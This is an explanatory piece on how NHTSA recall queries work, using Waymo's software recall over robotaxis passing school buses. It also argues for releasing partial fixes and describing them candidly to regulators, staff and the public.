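The US system acts mainly after a defect has appeared. NHTSA's defects office opens a *recall query* when a recall's remedy seems inadequate or the recall seems to cover too few vehicles, as Stout's *Q & A about Q’s* explains. A few incidents can be enough. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query into a Ford software update for frozen rear-view camera images after receiving five owners' complaints that the image still froze, along with reports from Ford.

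Another query that month concerns loose hardware in battery packs for trucks and buses. The first recalls were too narrow, like a software patch built around one incident, and the manufacturers widened them repeatedly, often after failures in vehicles they had left out. Nova Bus expanded its recall from four buses to 10, 16 and then 24, and Volvo Trucks went from 13 vehicles to 174.

NHTSA aims to complete a recall query within eight months, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. For the Waymo school-bus query, that would be early July 2027. The agency may be satisfied with the remedy and close the query. Insurance Journal reported that in April 2026, after software updates, the agency closed a different kind of investigation, into a remote driving feature on nearly 2.6 million Teslas. A query can also lead to a wider recall or a different repair, according to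 Autobytel's *All About the Recall Process*.

NHTSA can seek civil penalties from manufacturers that break safety law, and it has a consent order with Fiat Chrysler's US company over the company's failure to adequately remedy defective vehicles within a reasonable time. Formal action is fairly rare, though. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) reports 966 recalls but only 88 formal investigations in 2019, because manufacturers often chose to recall vehicles after discussions with the agency.

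According to the same document, NHTSA gets most of its information from consumers and manufacturers. A robotaxi fleet has no private owners to complain that a repair didn't work, so the agency depends more on the company and on outsiders such as the Austin school district. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had fully installed the fix, whether the recall was sufficient, and how the company would make sure its cars obeyed the law in future.

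A convincing answer to the query would start with how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally, by month and software version. Waymo could then give the cause of each incident after 17 November 2025 and show whether the priority logic played any part. It could rerun the original incidents on both versions, add tests on held-out conditions, list any regressions and explain what changed around March 2026.

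### When to release a partial fix

Waiting for a complete fix can do more harm than releasing an incomplete one. Suppose a failure causes 1.5 incidents a week, engineers need ten weeks to find and correct every cause, and a fix that prevents 60% of the incidents is ready after one week. Releasing the early fix would reduce the number of incidents over those ten weeks from 15 to about seven.

The early fix could also introduce a new failure. If one quick fix in five does so, the new failure would have to cause more than 4.5 equally serious incidents a week to cancel the average benefit. One in five is within the range that Yin and colleagues found for incorrect fixes of all kinds. The operator would probably notice that many incidents and roll back the fix. A temporary limit on operation carries even less risk, because it usually leaves the driving software unchanged.

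A stronger objection is that a partial fix reduces the pressure to finish the work. Incidents become rarer, so engineers have fewer to study and managers have less reason to fund that research. The operator must therefore tell its own staff, as well as regulators and the public, that the fix is partial. Someone who believes the failure is gone may stop searching the logs, lift a temporary limit or expand into a city where the remaining failures are common.

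Waymo did this when it called its flooded-road restrictions interim. In its acknowledgement, NHTSA told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report, so the record shows that the work is unfinished. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo told NHTSA in its filing that it had restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". In its school-bus filing, however, Waymo described the update as the remedy for the defect, not as an interim step.

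A useful description of a fix lists the conditions it covers, the known failures it leaves, the limits that stay in place, and the evidence that would justify lifting them. For the stopping vehicle's first patch, it could read: "This patch prevents collisions on wet, flat roads at night, but not on wet descents or on dry descents at night. The vehicle may not drive on descents when the road is wet or it is dark, until a new speed rule passes tests in those conditions."
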